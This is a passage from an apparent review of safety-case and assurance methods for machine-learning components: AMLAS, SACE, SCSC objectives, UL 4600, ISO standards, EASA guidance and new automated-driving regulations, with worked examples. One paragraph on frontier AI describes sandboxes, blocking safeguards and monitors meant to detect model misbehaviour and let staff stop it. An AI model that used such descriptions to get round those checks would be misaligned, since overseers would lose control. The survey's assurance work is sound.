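The developers can fill in every slot and still miss a problem. In the example, the images come from Germany, and the developers remove the signs that do not exist in the UK. But Germans drive on the right, so most signs are on the right of the picture, whereas most British signs are on the left. A detector trained on these images might learn to pay less attention to the left. The relevance claim, G3.4, is a good place for an assessor to raise this concern, but only if someone has thought of it.

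### AMLAS in use

Besides SMIRK, Paterson and colleagues describe applications to a wildfire alert system and to software that recommends treatment for sepsis. In a third application, to software for diagnosing prostate cancer, use in hospitals revealed a hazard the design team had missed, which was that the software could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The team had to return to the hazard analysis behind Stage 1. In the defence industry, UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026) announces a talk by a Thales engineer on aligning the assurance of naval camera systems with AMLAS.

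### Reinforcement learning

AMLAS was written mainly for supervised learning and has no obvious way to handle an agent that gathers its own data. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it as AMLAS-RL. The scoping stage stays the same. The largest change is in Stage 3, where plans for training, internal testing and verification replace the three data sets. The four data properties apply to the simulator and the agent's exploration of it. For example, accuracy means that the simulator reproduces real-world dynamics, and balance means that the agent explores widely enough and revisits states where necessary.

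Imrie and colleagues tried the method on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in unsafe zones. The developers' own tests suggested that it met all three requirements. The verification team then ran 500 ordinary trials and 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle:

| Measure | Requirement | Developers' tests | Ordinary verification | Starts near the obstacle |
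|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time in unsafe zones (average steps per mission) | No more than 20 steps | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Missions with a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The difficult starts revealed a weakness that the developers had missed, and Imrie and colleagues concluded that the team should go back to Stage 3. This is a good argument for keeping the verification plan secret from developers, as AMLAS-RL requires.

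The numbers are weaker evidence than they look. If the true success rate is exactly 60%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for 500 trials and 3.1 for 250, so chance could easily produce both the pass at 60.8% and the failure at 57.6%. The second requirement is that the vehicle will not spend longer than 20 steps in an unsafe zone, but the tests report an average. If half the missions spent one step there and half spent 30, the average would be 15.5, but half the missions would break the limit.

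The verification team also checked a mathematical model of the vehicle. As printed, the formal property for reaching the goal uses the code for a collision, so it requires the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions. The results are sensible, which suggests a misprint. AMLAS addresses the risk of such errors by having developers justify that the formal properties capture the intent of the safety requirement.

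### SACE and the whole system

A perfect stop-sign detector does not make a car safe, and Paterson and colleagues accept that developers have to combine AMLAS with guidance on the wider system. York's own guidance for this is SACE, which, as Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* puts it, "sits above" AMLAS. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, divide the work into eight stages. For a robot that delivers parcels around an office, they would involve:

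| Stage | What developers do |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define what the robot does by itself, where, and in which scenarios |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Find combinations of scenario, surroundings and decision that could cause harm, such as keeping its speed at a blind corner as a person approaches |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Specify how the robot must behave to control those hazards |
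| 4. Safety requirements | Break that behaviour down for each part of the design |
| 5. Design | Justify the design decisions |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Find and manage dangers that the design itself introduces |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Show that the robot stays safe if it leaves its intended domain |
| 8. Verification | Show by tests or proofs that it meets the requirements |

The level of detail matters from the beginning. Hawkins and colleagues point out that listing "doors" as part of the office is not enough, because some sensors cannot detect a door made of translucent material.

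The top-level pattern splits the claim that the system is safe throughout its life into safety inside and outside the operating context. For safety outside it, the developer has to show that the system can detect when it is leaving the context, has a strategy for staying safe, and remains safe during the transition. SMIRK would have lacked evidence that it could detect leaving the context, because its finished safety cage could not detect nightfall. Several SCSC objectives at different levels together cover the same problem.

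Version 1.1 appeared on 27 July 2026, about four years after version 1. Its change history lists revisions to Stage 8, including its document names and descriptions and its verification pattern, along with a few minor changes elsewhere. In Stage 8, developers now produce a strategy that explains how the verification activities work together, a plan with specific tests and reasons for them, a log of what people actually did, and the results. For testing, the pattern requires separate claims that the tests passed, that there were enough of them and that the team ran them in a trustworthy way.

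SACE assumes that the developer already has an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe", and it does not cover safety activities after deployment. The SCSC objectives on updates and monitoring cover some of these activities.

Its patterns can also lead developers to make claims that nobody can support. In Stage 1, the developer claims to have identified the relevant operating scenarios "completely and correctly", but Hawkins and colleagues say that no one can exhaustively specify the scenarios on an urban street. For such a street, a developer would do better to weaken the claim and state which scenarios might be missing.

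### Where the methods match

York's Body of Knowledge is a broader reference structure for assuring and regulating robots and autonomous systems. It separates a system into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and covers laws, ethics and the weighing of risks against benefits, which the objectives of the Safety Critical Systems Club (SCSC) mostly leave out. When the SCSC compared the two, it matched all its objectives to some part of the Body of Knowledge except the four on software and hardware, COM4-1 to COM5-2.

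The club also compared its objectives with the 2021 version of AMLAS. The middle column of the table gives the objectives that it named for each stage:

| AMLAS stage | SCSC objectives on similar topics | What one has and the other lacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | PLT1-2, PLT1-4, PLT4-1, ARC1-1, ARC1-4, COM2-1 to COM2-3 | AMLAS supplies a top-level claim |
| 2. Requirements | As for Stage 1, plus ARC1-5, ARC2-1, COM2-6, COM3-1, COM4-1, COM5-1 | AMLAS adds a claim that the translation is valid |
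| 3. Data | COM1-1 to COM1-4 | AMLAS requires written data requirements |
| 4. Learning | COM2-1 to COM2-3, COM2-5, COM3-1 | The SCSC objectives also require explainability (COM3-3) |
| 5. Verification | As for Stage 4, plus COM1-4 | AMLAS has a pattern for formal proofs |
| 6. Deployment | ARC1-1, ARC1-5, ARC2-1, PLT1-2, PLT1-4 to PLT1-6 | The SCSC objectives also cover updates (ARC3-1, ARC3-2) and hardware faults (COM5-2) |

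The club gave these only as examples, and they include 21 of its 44 objectives. Many of the other 23 concern people, interacting items, records and updates, which mostly belong to the wider system. It is a separate question whether such matching shows that the objectives are complete.

AMLAS has since moved closer to the objectives. In the 2025 version, developers list their assumptions about the chips, sensors and software libraries in the finished product, then check each one. Its patterns still have no specific claim about bit flips or the standard to which programmers wrote the code. AMLAS-RL narrows the gap on reinforcement learning, which the SCSC document has covered since 2022.

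### Adelard's templates and defeaters

Templates differ in how much thinking they require of the developer. Bloomfield and colleagues contrast a legal template for a will, where people only fill in the details, with a Microsoft Word template, which handles the routine parts and leaves the hard thinking to the writer. They wanted the Adelard templates to be "scaffolding" that helps developers work out and explain their own argument.

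Each step in such an argument uses one of five building blocks:

- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing.
- **Concretion** gives a vague claim a precise meaning.
- **Calculation or proof** derives a claim from other facts.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim directly to evidence.

The stop-sign detector shows why it helps to name the step. Its developers want to infer from tests on German images that the detector will work on British roads. This inference is a substitution, so it needs a side claim that the German images and British roads are equivalent in every respect that affects detection. An assessor can challenge that side claim with the defeater that British signs stand on the other side of the road.

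So far, this defeater only undercuts the argument, because it does not show that the detector fails in Britain. The developers could test the detector on images with signs on the left. If it performs equally well, the result is new evidence for the safety case. If it misses many of the signs, the developers have a rebutting defeater and must improve the detector.

Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops with defence staff and outside experts to find such objections. They also suggest building a counter-case, a deliberate attempt to refute the claim. Reviewers may still overlook a serious defeater, and there is no accepted way to calculate how much confidence a claim deserves once developers have answered the known defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues call this a research topic and expect people to rely on judgement in many cases.

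Paterson and colleagues criticise the Adelard templates for not showing how to link the argument to assurance and development work. The criticism has some merit, because AMLAS specifies which document to produce at each stage and where it enters the argument, whereas a team using the Adelard templates has to plan this itself.

### General-purpose and frontier AI

All these methods are easier to apply when a component has a definite job, such as finding stop signs. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, extends the approach to general-purpose AI. Four of its seven authors worked on AMLAS, and another, Philippa Ryan, worked on the Adelard templates. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The argument considers safety together with other ethical concerns, brings social and technical evidence into one case, and builds on established safety practice.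 Because a general-purpose model has so many possible uses, the developer's argument has to cover the system and setting in which people use it as well as the model itself.

Safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, are at an earlier stage. *Safety Cases* (2024) described sixteen arguments for developers to use and gave none of them full marks for practicality, strength and suitability for very powerful systems. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on these guidelines, a different employee must write a dissent report looking for flaws in each case, much like a search for defeaters, and every senior reviewer can veto the training run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of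 protection, including sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring, for models in research, in use by staff and after release. The three levels could apply here too, with the model as the computation, the sandbox and monitors around it as the architecture, and the product or research system as the platform. The claim that the model rarely misbehaves would then need its own support, separate from the support for claims that the monitors detect misbehaviour and that staff can stop it in time. The same model would also need a new platform-level argument if the company gave it access to email or a laboratory.

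### Choosing between patterns and open objectives

A pattern lets reviewers find the weak points of a safety case faster. An assessor who knows AMLAS can go straight to G2.3 in any case that follows it and ask whether the machine-learning requirements deliver what the system needs. A developer who follows only the SCSC objectives could file a good test score under COM2-1 without writing down why that score is good enough. The club expects evidence for each objective but leaves the developer to supply the inference from that evidence to safety.

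A pattern can lead people to fill in the slots and stop thinking. AMLAS already produces a lot of paperwork; Borg and colleagues counted 34 pieces of safety evidence. As with the delivery vehicle, a slot can contain an average that looks reasonable but cannot show that each mission stayed within its limit.

Form-filling has had serious consequences. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, cites Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave found that those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated its safety case as a paperwork exercise. People can treat a safety case with open objectives the same way, so avoiding patterns would not remove the danger.

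Open objectives suit a company that already has a mature safety process, because it can attach them to its existing documents. An aircraft manufacturer would gain little from rebuilding its safety case around York's stages. A team writing its first safety case for a learned component would probably do better with AMLAS, because the team is more likely to leave out a step in the reasoning than to find AMLAS's argument pattern restrictive.

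The team can then use the SCSC objectives to look for defeaters. From COM5-2, for example, the team might realize that a flipped bit could corrupt the stop-sign detector's weights after the detector has passed every test. If nothing in the AMLAS argument answers that objection, the team needs to add a claim that does.

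## Comparison with standards and regulations

A developer can choose between AMLAS and the SCSC objectives, but carmakers and aircraft manufacturers also have to meet industry standards and, increasingly, laws. Most of these standards and laws address only part of what the SCSC objectives cover, and several require things the objectives leave out.

### UL 4600 and its prompts

UL 4600 requires a "claim-based safety case" for a whole autonomous vehicle. UL, an American standards organisation, published the first edition as *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020). The standard contains long lists of prompts, which are topics the developer has to consider. Some prompts are mandatory, but developers can leave out others if they explain why. The standard does not set a maximum crash rate or a minimum test distance.

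The prompts make UL 4600 more specific than the objectives. PLT4-1 requires a developer to identify the elements of the environment that affect safety. A team could list vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians but forget deer. UL 4600 names animals, so the team would have to address them. But prompts help only with hazards that somebody has already thought of. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) calls the lists non-exhaustive and the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

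To show conformance, developers assess their own safety case and then have an independent assessor examine it. The SCSC objectives have no such scheme.

The Safety Critical Systems Club compared its objectives with a draft of UL 4600 dated 2 October 2019, about six months before the first edition. UL has since published three editions. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) revised the requirements on safety cases, hazards, sensors and object tracking, among others. The third edition added self-driving trucks in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). UL listed that edition as the most recent in June 2026.

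The Safety Critical Systems Club matched its objectives only to the 13 section headings in a draft of UL 4600. Headings such as "Risk Assessment" and "Maintenance" are so broad that revising a clause would rarely change a match, so the draft's age matters less. The matches also provide little information about detailed requirements. For example, the comparison would look the same if UL added a strict new requirement for sensors. The club warns that meeting its objectives does not guarantee compliance with UL 4600, or vice versa. It placed two of the 13 sections outside its scope, those on the safety case itself and on assessing conformance.

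### The Open Autonomy framework

Edge Case Research, the company that developed UL 4600 with UL, also produced a template for safety cases that comply with it. Wagner and Carlan published the first nine levels of this template, the Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework. Its top claim is that the automated driver is safe enough for its operational domain. Three claims support it:

- The organisations that build and operate the vehicle manage safety well and have a sound safety culture.
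- Engineers designed and tested the vehicle rigorously against the hazards they identified.
- The organisations deal properly with hazards that they discover in use.

Evidence for most of the SCSC objectives would support the claim about design and testing. Evidence for PLT1-6 and the objectives on records would support the claim about hazards discovered in use. No objective corresponds to the claim about organisations, because the working group left organisational matters to a company's safety management system.

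Wagner and Carlan include organisations because no new car has driven far enough to prove that it is safer than human drivers. The framework instead bases the decision to launch on a combination of validation, engineering rigour, feedback after launch and safety culture, which Wagner and Carlan call "positive trust balance". It also rules out accepting poor quality at launch on the grounds that later updates will fix it.

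This approach is realistic given the limited evidence available at launch, but it makes the conclusion depend partly on trust in the company. A good safety culture cannot make up for a detector that misses pedestrians. Culture is also hard to judge from policies. Uber prohibited phone use in its test cars, but the operator in its fatal 2018 crash was distracted by her phone. An assessor would learn more from what the company did under pressure, such as whether it stopped testing when a safety indicator crossed its threshold.

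### Malfunctions and insufficient performance

The two main safety standards for cars cover different causes of harm. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), deals with systems that work as designed but do not perform well enough. Security has its own standard, ISO/SAE 21434. If a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, the relevant standard depends on the reason:

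| Why the car did not brake | Standard |
|---|---|
| A flipped bit corrupted one of the detector's weights | ISO 26262 |
| A programmer made a mistake in the braking software | ISO 26262 |
| Low sun dazzled a camera that was working to specification | ISO 21448 |
| The training data contained too few people in dark clothes | ISO 21448 |
| An attacker tampered with the software | ISO/SAE 21434 |

The current edition of ISO 26262, published in 2018, requires developers to grade each hazard and apply methods that suit the grade. More serious grades also require reviewers to be more independent. Wagner and Carlan note that Part 2 requires a safety case that compiles the documents produced during development. The standard covers the computation's code and chips and much of the architecture's fault tolerance, but its coverage of learned behaviour has the gaps that Salay and Czarnecki identified.

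ISO published ISO 21448 as a full standard in 2022. Under this standard, developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that expose a weakness in the design. They then reduce the number of known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. Finally, they argue that the remaining risk meets an acceptance criterion, which can be a number, such as a maximum rate of incidents per hour.

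Such a criterion can make testing more practical. Suppose a developer accepts at most one serious injury from ghost braking per 100 million hours. Not every ghost braking event injures someone, so the permitted rate of events is higher:

permitted events per hour = permitted injuries per hour / (P₁ × P₂ × P₃)

Here P₁ is the chance that another vehicle is close behind, P₂ the chance that it then fails to avoid a collision, and P₃ the chance that the collision causes a serious injury. With values of 5%, 10% and 2%, the car is allowed to brake for no reason at most once in 10,000 hours. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 30,000 hours without such an event, compared with about 300 million hours to test the injury rate directly. This reduction in testing depends on the three probabilities. If another vehicle is close behind 20% of the time, the limit becomes once in 40,000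 hours.

Unknown hazards are harder to quantify. One statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, uses the causes that have appeared only once:

chance that the next event has a new cause ≈ causes seen exactly once / events recorded

If a test fleet records 2,000 ghost braking events and 40 causes appear only once, about 2% of future events will have a cause nobody has seen before. The estimate does not measure how dangerous those causes will be.

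Several SCSC objectives overlap with ISO 21448, including COM2-4 on the limits of performance, ARC1-5 on wrong outputs and PLT4-1 on the environment. These objectives do not require a numerical criterion. ISO 21448 was not written specifically for machine learning, so developers need more detailed guidance on training data.

### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, provides some of that guidance. It covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage its data, justify design choices, verify the trained model, analyse how it could fail and plan how to monitor it in use. They also have to establish confidence in their machine-learning tools and write an assurance argument for the AI system.

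ISO/PAS 8800 is the car industry document closest to the computation-level objectives. For the stop-sign detector, it would cover the images and the trained network, while ISO 26262 would still cover faults in the processor. ISO/PAS 8800 also deals with safeguards around the network, but it leaves most of the argument about the whole car to other standards.

ISO can publish a publicly available specification (PAS) with less agreement than a full standard needs, so a PAS may change more than an established standard. The club's published comparisons predate the PAS.

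### The road system around the vehicle

MISRA, a consortium known for its C programming rules, published guidelines in 2019 for the safety argument that ISO 26262 requires. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) covers the wider context of such an argument. It treats personal transport as a service and starts from the claim that everyone involved has taken appropriate measures to stop the service from harming people. It divides this claim into claims about the vehicle, the people inside it, and the road network with its supporting services.

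MISRA warns that meeting all three claims does not necessarily establish the top one, because one party may have made a false assumption about another. At roadworks, for example, a car's developer may assume that contractors will always mark a closed lane with standard signs, and the contractors may assume that every driver will understand a worker's wave. Both can follow their own procedures, and the car may still drive into the closure.

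No organisation is responsible for checking that these assumptions are compatible. MISRA thinks this is unlikely to change and doubts that contracts between all the parties would be practical. It recommends that each organisation document its important assumptions about the others. PLT2-1 and PLT4-1 would help a developer identify such assumptions, but only from the platform's side.

MISRA's paper also follows a vehicle from development through manufacturing and use to decommissioning. Manufacturing errors can undermine good test results. If a factory mounts a camera two degrees out of line, a pedestrian 80 metres away will appear about 2.8 metres to one side. The SCSC objectives cover sensor failures and the people who calibrate sensors, but none deals specifically with manufacturing or disposal.

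The paper is a white paper rather than a standard, so developers cannot conform to it. MISRA said it had no plans to take these ideas further.

### Learning assurance in aviation

For learned components, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, proposes "learning assurance" in place of tracing requirements down to code. Its 2024 guidance describes a W-shaped process, which adds steps for data and training to the usual sequence of design followed by verification:

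1. Define the component's requirements and operational domain.
2. Specify, collect and check the data.
3. Train the model and verify it on independent data.
4. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware.
5. Verify that the converted model still has the properties established earlier.

For the landing drone, step 5 would catch a network that confuses "approach" with "landed" after engineers store its weights at lower precision. COM5-1 and COM5-2 also cover hardware but do not make this second verification a separate objective.

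EASA's guidance also covers human factors and ethics, so it includes platform-level concerns. It applies to AI that assists people or works in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on proposed rules based on this work.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been preparing a joint document, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. It sets out a process for developing and certifying aeronautical products that contain machine learning, and manufacturers could use it much as they use DO-178C for conventional software. It was still a draft in 2025. The draft concentrates on models that finish learning before they enter service, whereas the SCSC objectives also address reinforcement learning and components that keep learning in use.

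### The UN regulation on automated driving

Governments are starting to require safety cases by law. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the difference:

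- **UN Regulation.** This version is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, including Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals.
- **Global Technical Regulation.** This version is for a group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether and how to turn it into national law.

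The UN Regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) called it "Draft United Nations Regulation No. [185]" in its official notice of 30 July. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. Countries can choose not to apply it.

Both versions require a safety management system, a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence, and monitoring after launch. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) lists "submission of a valid Safety Case" among the draft's provisions. The approval authority or another assessor reviews the case. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative said in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict pass/fail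 tests. The rules apply only to systems that can do all the driving within their operational domain, so they would not cover a driver aid like SMIRK.

The system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs summarises proposed guidance that would let manufacturers decide how to apply this benchmark if they explain their approach. They could compare the system with a model of a driver or examine whether it behaves as a competent and careful driver should.

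The choice can change the result. A model driver who reacts in one second and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 45 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If a child runs out 40 metres ahead, the model driver hits the child, so a car that does the same would match the benchmark. But a careful driver might have slowed to 10 metres per second on seeing children beside the road, and would then have stopped in about 16 metres. A manufacturer that compares only emergency braking would miss this difference.

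Several gaps remain. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises papers from the autumn 2026 meetings at which officials began planning amendments:

- Britain found requirements in the UN Regulation with no matching provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement. A manufacturer could therefore have a duty that no assessor is clearly told to check.
- Japan proposed a review of "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decisions. Its concerns include reproducing the model's behaviour and finding the cause of an accident, which COM3-3, COM3-4 and ARC2-3 already address.
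- The Netherlands presented a management system for AI that would cover data, model development and changes through a company's processes. It would avoid separate approval of each model update. Under ARC3-1, by contrast, the developer needs evidence that each update is appropriate, and a good process alone might not catch an update that misses more wheelchair users.

The British government and its vehicle approval agency also considered whether a supplier could get a driving system approved separately from the car. This would avoid repeating the same assessment for every model, but officials would have to divide the requirements between the supplier and the carmaker. They could divide them using the three levels, with the supplier making the safety case for the computation and most of the architecture, and the carmaker making it for the platform. The two companies would have to share assumptions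 about, for example, braking performance and camera position.

### Other national and regional rules

The European Union's existing rules for automated vehicles require manufacturers to have a safety management system and set criteria for judging whether their safety concept deals with the relevant scenarios, hazards and risks. A manufacturer would need much of the content of a safety case to satisfy these criteria. According to Inside Global Tech, the EU is expected to add the UN Regulation to its approval system.

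The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems in force in May 2026. The American regulator has since begun updating its voluntary guidance and lists the safety case as a possible chapter. Comments are open until 31 July 2027. China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

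### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

British law is less explicit about safety cases. Under section 1 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the "self-driving test" if its makers intend one of its features to let it travel autonomously and it can do so "safely and legally". The test does not prescribe a form of proof.

A study by HORIBA MIRA (2023) for the British transport department proposed that manufacturers submit a safety case report. The report would contain evidence about the vehicle, its safety analysis, its tests and the company's safety management, and an argument that this evidence is sufficient. The proposal would let companies choose their own assurance methods, much as the SCSC objectives do. It was advice and did not create a legal duty.

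The UK government has yet to settle how authorisation will work. On 17 June it opened a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), on the principles for deciding whether a vehicle is safe enough. It said it would consult later on the details of the authorisation process. Those details will determine whether an applicant must present a safety case. In *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), Jones Day expects the whole Act to come into force from late 2027.

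Companies can start automated passenger services sooner because regulations on permits for services that resemble taxis or buses took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Khastgir's *Expert comment Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026). Burges Salmon's *The new GB self-driving pilot scheme and automated passenger service pilot guidance* explains that applicants must describe their safety management, their incident response and how they look after passengers. These descriptions would support platform-level claims, particularly about people, but would provide little evidence about a detector's training data.

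### Coverage by level

In the table, "main" marks the level at which a standard or regulation sets most of its requirements. A developer may still need evidence from the other levels to meet those requirements.

| Instrument | Computation | Architecture | Platform | How conformance is judged | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Partly | Partly | Main | Self-assessment and independent assessment | Third edition, 2023 |
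| Open Autonomy framework | Partly | Partly | Main | Supports a UL 4600 safety case | Published 2024 |
| ISO 26262 | Code and chips | Main | Partly | Reviews that depend on the risk grade | Second edition, 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Partly | Partly | Main | Argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | Published 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Main | Partly | Little | Assurance argument for the AI system | Specification, 2024 |
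| MISRA white paper | No | No | Partly, plus the road system | No scheme | Published 2024 |
| EASA guidance | Main | Partly | Partly | Regulator reviews the evidence | Guidance 2024, rules proposed 2025 |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Main | Partly | Little | Evidence for certification | Draft in 2025 |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Little | Partly | Main | Authority reviews the safety case and tests | Not in force before late January 2027 |
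| Automated Vehicles Act | Little | Little | Main | Government authorises the vehicle | Expected fully in force from late 2027 |

These instruments are meant for road vehicles or aircraft, not for the hospital's diagnosis application. Many of UL 4600's prompts would apply to other autonomous systems, but it does not separate these from the prompts about roads. The SCSC objectives apply to the diagnosis application without changes. PLT1-1 also seems to have no real counterpart in the instruments, since they set conditions for using machine learning but do not generally require a developer to justify choosing it over conventional software.

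A developer could meet all 44 objectives without writing a safety case, because the club leaves the form of the argument and its later updates out of scope. The objectives do not require an independent assessor for the whole case, a comparison with human drivers or reports to a public authority. They also do not cover compliance with traffic law. For example, a car might safely cross a solid white line to get past an obstacle when the law forbids it. That could be acceptable under PLT1-2, but a British authority would also have to ask whether the car can drive legally.

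## How strong the case for the objectives is

Some of these gaps are deliberate, because the working group left certain subjects to other documents. The group may also have overlooked something. Even a complete set of objectives might not make a system safer, and the Safety Critical Systems Club has published far more evidence about whether the objectives are complete than about whether they improve safety.

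### The argument for completeness

The argument in the 2022 edition runs as follows:

1. Other people have published frameworks, standards and checklists on similar subjects.
2. The group matched the contents of these documents to its own projections and objectives.
3. It collected whatever did not fit, in some cases under the heading "Not Addressed".
4. It found nothing there that was both significant and within its scope.
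5. The objectives therefore probably have no significant omissions.

In 2022 the Safety Critical Systems Club concluded only that such checks gave "some confidence" in the objectives. In 2024 it cited the same comparisons but wrote that confidence "has been established". The table shows what the club compared, and its last column counts documents with an author who also contributed to the objectives.

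| Part of the objectives | Compared with | Level of detail | Shared authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation projections | Six frameworks | Mostly headings and goals | 2 |
| Computation objectives | A 1996 list for neural networks and the 2018 analysis of ISO 26262 | Single requirements | 0 |
| Architecture projections | Nothing | | |
| Platform projections | Six frameworks | Top-level elements | 2 |
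| All objectives | York's Body of Knowledge, AMLAS, UL 4600, the OECD's AI principles and an EU checklist | From section headings to single questions | 2 |

York's Body of Knowledge appears in two rows, so there are 18 documents in total.

### How coarse the matches are

The Safety Critical Systems Club calls the matches between its objectives and the two lists of requirements "top-level and approximate". One of the 18 requirements in the 1996 list is to investigate a network's behaviour over "the whole of the input space". The club matched this to COM2-5, which requires only "an appropriate level of coverage". A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions, so COM2-5 is more realistic. But it is also much weaker, and the table of matches does not show the difference.

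Some entries look like mistakes. The club matched a requirement about the network's development model to COM5-1, on hardware standards, although COM4-1, on software standards, seems closer. It also assigned the decision whether to use machine learning at all to the architecture level, although PLT1-1 is the objective that covers it. These mistakes suggest that nobody checked every entry closely, but they don't reveal a missing objective.

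Broad headings can hide omissions. The lifecycle section of UL 4600 includes manufacturing and disposal. The club replied that its objectives address "aspects" of the lifecycle and gave three examples, on maintenance information, monitoring and training. None of these would lead a developer to check whether the factory had mounted the cameras straight. The comparison with the OECD's five principles is even broader. One principle is that AI must be robust, secure and safe, and the club considers all its objectives arguably relevant to it. Almost any set of safety objectives would match that principle, so the match provides almost no evidence that the club's set is complete.

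The comparison with the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, a self-assessment questionnaire from 2020, is more informative. The club matched 47 of its 68 questions to at least one objective. It considered most of the other 21 out of scope, including those on data protection law and effects on jobs.

Three of the 47 questions ask whether people have a way to report problems, such as poor performance or a security weakness. The club matched all three to PLT1-6, but noted each time that the objective is about monitoring rather than such reports. This gap matters for safety because a cyclist who swerved to avoid a car may know about a hazard that the car never recorded. A developer could set up a reporting line as part of PLT1-6, but could also meet the objective without one.

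### Problems the group set aside

The comparisons did find a serious candidate for a new objective. The safety argument by Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann includes the goal that a component behaves uniformly "over critical classes of situations". The club listed this goal under "Not Addressed". It said it was unclear whether every computation needs uniform behaviour, and that a project that needs it could make it a requirement under the task projection.

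Google's rubric includes a related test, which checks a model's quality on important slices of the data. The club compared its projections only with the rubric's four headings, not with the 28 tests under them.

Two published sources had therefore raised the problem that later appeared in SMIRK, where an acceptable average hid many missed detections of one road worker. The club had a point about the word "uniform", since a detector can reasonably perform better at 10 metres than at 80. But an objective could require developers to report results separately for each critical group without requiring them to be equal. The "Very High" grade includes checks for bias and rare events, which might expose differences between groups, but no objective explicitly requires separate results.

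Another candidate, managing assurance deficits, came from York's Body of Knowledge. Assurance deficits are gaps in the evidence or reasoning behind a claim. The club put managing them out of scope and expected it to "occur naturally" as developers worked through the objectives. That expectation is optimistic, because people who believe a system is safe have little reason to look for gaps in the argument.

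### Shared authors and shared blind spots

At least five of the 18 documents had an author who also contributed to the objectives. Rob Ashmore co-wrote the revised "four plus one" principles, Catherine Menon and Rob Alexander wrote a set of ethical principles, and John Birch presented the HORIBA MIRA framework. Richard Hawkins wrote the description of York's Body of Knowledge that the club used and was the first author of AMLAS. The club lists him as a contributor only to the 2022 edition, so its earlier comparison with the Body of Knowledge may have been more independent than its comparison with AMLAS.

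An author who worked on both documents can match them more accurately, but shared authorship also makes the documents more likely to omit the same things. Separate authors can also overlook the same topics. Suppose that 50 topics matter for safety and that two groups each list 90% of them independently. On average, 0.5 topics will be missing from both lists (50 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose that nobody in the field knows about five of the topics, and that each group independently lists 90% of the other 45. On average, about 5.5 topics will be missing from both lists. About 90% of one group's list will match the other's in both cases, so comparing the lists cannot show which case applies.

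Such topics do exist. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), safety considerations are not always apparent until a system operates in the real world. The club's comparators also predate the wide use of large language models. A developer who rewrites the instructions of a robot's language model has to interpret "adaptation" broadly to cover the change.

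The club replies that it did not derive the computation-level objectives mainly from the two lists of requirements, so comparing the objectives with those lists is a genuine check. It regards the difference between its approach and York's as a strength, because two approaches to largely the same question are less likely to overlook something. The 2022 edition also had 33 named contributors, from sectors including health care, defence and shipping, although the club notes that they do not necessarily agree with all of it.

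These replies make it unlikely that the objectives omit a large topic that was well known by 2021. They are less persuasive for the architecture level, which had no comparator of its own, and for anything engineers have learned since.

### The known issues

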